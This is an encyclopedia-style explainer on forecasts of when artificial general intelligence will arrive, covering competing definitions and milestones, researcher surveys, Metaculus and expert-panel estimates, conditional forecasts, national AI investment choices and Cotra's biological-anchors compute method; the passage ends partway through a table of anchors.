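# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how national choices of AI applications affect them

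## What an AGI forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could write software, draft a contract and plan an experiment without engineers rebuilding it for each job. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002, but predictions of its arrival are older. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

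Forecasters now regularly publish such predictions, which they call timelines, with dates ranging from 2027 to the next century. The dates matter for national policy because countries put their money and talent into different uses of AI, and some uses may bring AGI sooner than others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that much of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters use "AGI" for different events, but that people who share a definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

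### Why AGI has no single threshold

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most". Sarma and colleagues compare this definition with several others. One group of researchers scores AI against a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Other forecasters prefer the term "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did and doesn't require it to pass any test of ability.

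When AGI is defined loosely, people can look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Others, including Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim.

A forecast that doesn't define AGI is also hard to score. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026) points this out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, and contrasts Benaich's prediction with that of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. Its median forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving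 by 2050. Because Benaich didn't define AGI, the two forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other.

The definition matters more when the forecast dates are closer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take.

### Five milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term AGI for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones. Three of them appear below, followed by two from a large survey of AI researchers. The five are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

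| Milestone | What has to be true | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | The AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
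| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation completely | Yes |

The wording for the automated coder comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and it compares the loss from removing the machines with the loss from removing the people. Cotra separates three thresholds for any line of work. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep the work going with no people. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would improve the results, as it already would in chess. An automated coder in this sense need only have reached parity in coding, so human engineers could still be better at many parts of the job.

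A superhuman AI researcher also needs what the field calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds limits on computing power to both definitions. The AI must do the coding with 5% of the company's computing power and the research with 1%. The milestone is narrow, and an AI could reach it while being bad at other work, such as law. Forecasters watch it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

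Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe top-expert-dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work. Under the more exact test in the group's 2025 model, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. An AI could therefore pass the test while most remote workers still had their jobs.

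AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap that is hard to explain. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that occupations are bundles of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents may have pictured people staying on in a few roles, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions through. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. Respondents may well have meant that, but the survey's wording was about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which depends on what machines could do rather than what employers adopt.

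The definition of HLMI also varies. Sarma and colleagues give another, older definition, in which machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits the term to cognitive tasks.

### Existing, spreading and changing the economy

After choosing an ability, a forecaster must also specify which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely in products and workplaces. Its effects on productivity, employment or national security appear later still.

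The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its release. A very capable AI might also help people adopt it. A long delay is possible, but the history of electricity is weak evidence about how long it would be.

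A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. In 2030 a company might have a system in its own data centre that does most cognitive work at human level. Hospitals, banks and ministries would still have to clear it with their lawyers, pay for enough computing power and reorganise jobs around it. Employment figures might hardly move for fifteen years, a shorter delay than with electricity.

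OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but the research group Epoch AI observed that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark a poor guide to job automation. If that is right, slow adoption explains only part of the gap between scores and economic effects, and the models were less able to do the jobs than expected from their scores.

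Other people who talk about timelines mean different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists several, including the first impact in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### How to read a spread of dates

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a long-running example in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question that Anthony posted in 2020. In late October 2025 the pooled forecast stood as follows:

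- 25% likely by October 2028
- 50% likely by June 2033
- 75% likely by June 2045

The forecasters think AGI is as likely to arrive after June 2033, their median date, as before it. People tend to shorten this to "AGI in 2033". The forecasters also see a 25% chance that AGI arrives by October 2028 and a 25% chance that nothing meets the definition before the middle of 2045. The 25% date is less than five years before the median, while the 75% date is about twelve years after it. Because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades late, the average of all the possible dates falls well after the median.

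The median also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if nobody changes their mind about how hard AGI is. Suppose October 2028 passes without AGI and forecasters learn nothing else. They must then drop the 25% probability they had assigned to earlier dates and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The chance of AGI by June 2033 was 50%, of which 25 points remain, so it becomes 25 divided by 75, or about 33%. The new median falls between 2033 and 2045.

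By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and the median was still 2033. The review criticizes the definition of AGI behind these numbers, which has four conditions. One requires general robotic abilities, which a system could do most remote jobs without. None requires carrying out long independent projects or producing new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

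### Conditional forecasts

Some forecasts apply only if a stated assumption is true. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development by a substantial amount, the forecast no longer applies, and a later arrival would not make it wrong.

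To get the overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely the assumption is to hold. In a made-up example, the milestone is 60% likely in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology could publish different figures because they disagree about politics.

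A forecast can also be conditional on a piece of evidence. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in general prediction. Participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given several hypothetical findings.

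Conditional forecasts are the useful ones for anyone who has to choose a policy. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change the odds. They want forecasters to ask how timelines shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

Even a conditional forecast is not a claim about causes, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out. Suppose forecasters expect AGI earlier in worlds where a government spends heavily on AI for science. The spending might speed up progress, or it might equally be that governments spend heavily once AI is already advancing fast. The forecast would be accurate in either case, so a minister who raised spending because of it might change nothing.

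### Compute, effective compute and time horizon

Many forecasts rest on measured trends, and three quantities come up constantly.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It depends on chips, the data centres that house them and the money to pay for both.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains a model with ten times as much computing power as before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. A company with better algorithms can therefore have much more effective compute than another with identical chips.

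Time horizon measures the length of task that an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled human rather than how long it takes the AI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* describes it as the time humans need for the hardest tasks that AIs can do. A time horizon is always given for a particular success rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long.

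The AI Futures Project has used time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the author similarly suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for this purpose.

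### What counts as a national bet

A country makes a national bet when it concentrates money, compute, talent and policy on particular uses of AI. The state may plan the bet, or it may be the combined result of what the country's companies decide to build.

Public argument about AI strategy often confuses the choice of which applications to pursue, such as AI that writes code and does research, AI for factories, or robots, with two other decisions. The first is how fast to advance the frontier, the most capable AI in existence at a given time. Lifland and colleagues address this decision when they call for developers to pause or "pace" frontier AI. The second is who may have AI chips, which a country can decide if it has influence over their supply. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions,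 according to a report from The Verge relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

A country makes several decisions that can change when AGI arrives, but only the decision about what to build is a choice of application. Countries usually make these decisions together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. For example, if a country that cannot buy enough chips puts its effort into factory AI and then falls behind at the frontier, the chip shortage might account for the whole delay.

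## The range of published estimates and why they differ

The latest forecasts for the arrival of AGI, or something close to it, range from the end of 2026 to the end of the century. Some come from polls of hundreds of people and others from a single executive speaking at Davos, so some deserve much more trust than others.

The largest poll covers researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's standing panel, which answered in April and May 2026. The Metaculus figure below comes from a copy of the question page that Longterm Wiki, a reference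 site, saved on 15 March 2026.

The dates for company leaders and for Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). That article misstates the median of an earlier researcher survey by seven years, so its accounts of what each person said may also be imprecise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as expecting AGI to take several decades.

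| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI | By the end of 2026 | TechBullion |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | TechBullion |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months | TechBullion |
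| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | TechBullion |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | General AI that meets four conditions | Median September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
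| Andrej Karpathy | Early 2026 | AGI | About ten years away | TechBullion |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | Median 2042 | Portfolio |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Ege Erdil | Undated | AGI | Several decades away | Epoch AI |
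| AI researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | Median 2098 | Portfolio |

People betting money on prediction markets were more cautious than the executives. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2027.

### The researcher surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-documented survey round, which took place in autumn 2023. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible and told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

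Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it may differ from the date a typical respondent would give.

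AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, and the later figures come from Portfolio and from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

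The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. During that last year, OpenAI released GPT-4 and its rivals released their own chatbots. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027.

AI has since done some tasks sooner than they predicted. In 2023 they thought AI would take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2024 round, the median date for solving a famous problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

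The HLMI date may not be off by as much as the mathematics forecast was, because HLMI also covers manual work. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years for a machine to be able to wire a new house, and no comparable surprise has proved that estimate wrong.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys and 56 years in the fourth. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, dismisses the pair of dates as nonsensical and treats the HLMI date as the better considered one.

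Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or an economic collapse could reasonably have given a later date for full automation. But this would explain most of the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

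Another possible explanation is that people pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The respondents' examples count against this. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, and the next largest, 77, under the sciences. Many respondents seem to have been thinking of jobs like their own.

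The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before dating full automation, respondents had estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be even harder to automate. Those who dated HLMI had not done this first. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for "all jobs" than someone who hasn't.

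The same thing may have happened with single tasks. Respondents expected the famous mathematics problem to take 27 years but HLMI to take only 24, even though the survey defines HLMI as including every task, so it can't arrive before AI can solve that problem.

Part of the gap may also come from how the dates were calculated. The year 2116 was 93 years away, and half the respondents usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead. If they thought full automation was unlikely within 50 years, their date came from extending the curve fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

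Even the HLMI date depends heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. The questions stayed nearly the same across surveys, which makes the surveys better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular year.

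### Metaculus and its four conditions

Metaculus users forecast when someone will publicly announce a single, unified AI system that meets four conditions:

- It can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to tell it from a human. Under the question's criteria, participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
- It has general robotic abilities. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it can put together a complicated model car, for which the question uses a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 as the example.
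- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional fields, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on its first attempt.

The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers, or to describe its progress while it builds the car. A company couldn't meet the definition by packaging four specialised programs together.

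Two of the conditions, the exam and the programming exercises, are old tests that require much less than current AI can do, and the model car may now be the hardest condition to meet. If so, the Metaculus date depends on progress in robotics, unlike most of the other dates in the table.

In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By about February 2025 the median had fallen to April 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. It rose to June 2033 by October 2025, then fell slightly to September 2032 by March 2026.

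### Shorter, longer and shorter again

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when the Metaculus median was near its earliest. *AI 2027* followed the path its writers considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. By the end of the year, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the automated coder.

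Forecast dates then moved earlier through 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved that median forward to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own forecast forward by a similar amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's AI was improving on well-specified tests about twice as fast as in earlier years, mainly because AI was helping with the research. Until then Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Within a week of the report, all the forecasters who wrote the group's update expected such a researcher in 2027. In August, a speed-up this large by November had a chance of under 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

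These reversals are small next to the differences between forecasters. The Metaculus forecast moved by about three years in 2025, while the middle half of its users' probability in October of that year covered almost seventeen years. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by little more than a year in early 2026, but Erdil's forecast differs from his by decades.

### How much the definitions explain

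Published estimates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. One person could, without contradiction, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and full automation of labour in 2098.

Definitions can't explain the remaining differences between estimates, because several harder milestones have earlier dates. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, yet its experts predict AGI in 2050, eight years after the researchers' date for HLMI. The Metaculus definition requires a robot that can build a model car, and users there still expect AGI in the early 2030s.

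The AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's are more comparable because neither top-expert-dominating AI, the Project's term, nor the panel's AGI includes physical work. But the panel measures AI against a professional at the 90th percentile and counts only systems on sale to customers, while the AI Futures Project measures it against the best human experts.

The panel's milestone is stricter in one way, because a system that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count, but it requires less skill. Lifland and colleagues give their milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts expect theirs about 22 years later. A delay of a year or two between invention and sale would explain little of that gap.

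The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. By 2065, the conditional chance is 75% and the overall chance about 60%. Without the assumption, the experts' median date would fall in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

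The question was also about opinion, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. A similar question caused an argument in 2025 (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). Panellists had predicted what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

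Disagreement remains large even inside the panel, where everyone uses the same definition. The experts' forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years. That range leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions in the panel's early rounds, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

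The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about disagreement among forecasts that use the same definition. Language models drafted most of that review, so the panel's data are better evidence.

Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. The poll was small and online, so it is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks, but a vague threshold makes it easy to conclude that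 AGI is near or already here.

### Different evidence, or different readings of it

Some of the forecasts in the table were old by the end of 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, and Portfolio notes that their answers were more than 18 months old on publication. The panel answered about six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

Newer information would probably change the panel's date, but its past forecasts suggest the change would be modest. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. At that pace, the panel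 would take a long time to reach the AI Futures Project's dates, although METR's findings could shift its forecasts more than most news does because they bear more directly on AGI.

Forecasters also can't all see the same evidence. METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from the public version of their report because it could have helped competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a sceptic who found too much missing from the report, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. An outsider could reasonably give the report little weight, while an insider who has seen the figures could reasonably give it more.

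*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Access to private evidence might help explain the difference, but people who expect fast progress may also choose to work at those companies, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

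Shared evidence does little to resolve these disagreements either. Epoch AI compared how well people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted AI progress in 2025. The two groups did about equally well. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been chance. Two people can therefore agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores will lead to. Lifland and Erdil took opposite sides of that argument when Lifland's median was around 2031.

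Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doubt does not necessarily mean that they expect AGI to arrive late. In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought that AGI existed already or would arrive within five years. At least 18% held both views, so many researchers seem to expect the breakthrough soon.

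### Bias

A survey's result can depend on who answers it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, a field whose members had already committed their careers to the view that general intelligence is possible. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

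AI Impacts took more care. It paid participants, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace reports a 15% response rate and checks which groups were underrepresented. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. With a representative share of them, the survey would have given an earlier date.

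The 2024 round had a response rate of 10%, and the researchers who ran it think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If those staff expect faster progress, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest, their absence also makes the survey's date later than a representative sample would give. Selection would then explain part of the gap between the surveyed researchers and the people who forecast the earliest dates, but nobody has measured how much.

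Company leaders have an incentive to predict AGI soon because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that some of the grandest claims may be marketing. The leaders' record gives this suspicion some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. Three of the misses were by company leaders: Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

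Commercial interest can't fully explain the early forecasts, because the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and its dates are among the earliest. But the project does want governments and companies to pause or slow frontier AI, and an early date makes that case more urgent. Readers who discount Amodei's date because he sells AI have a similar reason to discount the project's dates somewhat.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait for AGI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The predicted arrival date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. These results don't fit the much older suspicion that experts always place AGI near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check, because the predicted wait would then have stayed roughly constant.

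The suspicion fits some other forecasts better. Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and, when that failed, by 2026. The median Metaculus forecast was about five years away in early 2025, nearly eight years away that autumn and six and a half years away the following March, but that period is too short to distinguish a habit of pushing the date back from ordinary changes of mind.

### How earlier predictions turned out

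Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but many of the same people also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. Todd compared those predictions with what happened and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually slightly too early, and what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

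Forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, show how large the errors have been. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

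The panel's more recent forecasts had the same problem. In spring 2026 its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage tasks of about 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The same experts gave the panel's AGI date, which is a reason to suspect that it is also too late.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it was off by less than many critics expected. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Benaich's "AGI 2027" can't be scored because it doesn't define AGI, but Lee reports that Benaich graded his own ten predictions for the previous year and counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

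Todd's comparison has limits. He argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he was judging a debate in which he had taken a side. All the results come from about 18 months of unusually fast progress, and most concern test scores and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

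## How compute, funding and data are turned into dates

A survey asks people for a date. A compute-based forecast calculates one from quantities that researchers can measure, such as chip prices and spending on data centres. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute a developer would need to train AGI.
2. Project how much effective compute the best-funded developer will be able to afford in each future year.
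3. Find the year in which the amount available reaches the amount needed.

The second step is easier because the trends have been fairly steady. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit of computing. Multiplying these gives growth of 11.25 times a year, which the report rounds down to ten because every factor is uncertain.

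At that pace, a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is three years away. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued as before, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year and the milestone would be a little over four and a half years away. Fast growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes about how much compute is needed. At tenfold growth a year, overestimating that amount by a factor of ten makes the forecast only one year too late.

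The first step is harder because nobody has trained an AGI that could be measured. The best-known attempt at this step used the human brain instead.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, and their dates for AGI tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra argued in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), that these dates were too early because they left out the computation needed to find the right program to run on such a computer. Modern AI developers find that program through training, which requires running the system an enormous number of times.

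Her formula for most of the estimates, in simplified form, is:

*training compute = computation per subjective second × data points × subjective seconds per data point*

A subjective second is the time an AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words.

Cotra based the first term on a study of the brain by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), which estimated how many signals pass between neurons each second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second to match the brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. Cotra's best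 guess for an AI was ten times higher, mainly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail.

The second term comes from measurements of how much data neural networks need as they grow. Cotra's median was 22 trillion data points, according to a reader's comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

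The third term is the effective horizon length, Cotra's name for how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has made it better or worse. An AI predicting the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, but one running a company might not get useful feedback for months. Cotra considered lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and regarded this length as her largest source of uncertainty. The effective horizon length differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished AI can complete.

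Suppose an AI performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 22 trillion data points, each about nine hours long. Training it would take about 7 × 10³³ operations, or about 70 billion times the roughly 10²³ used to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020.

There is no obviously correct way to say how much computing went into "training" a human brain, so Cotra used six estimates and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

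| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each data point lasts up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The AI has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
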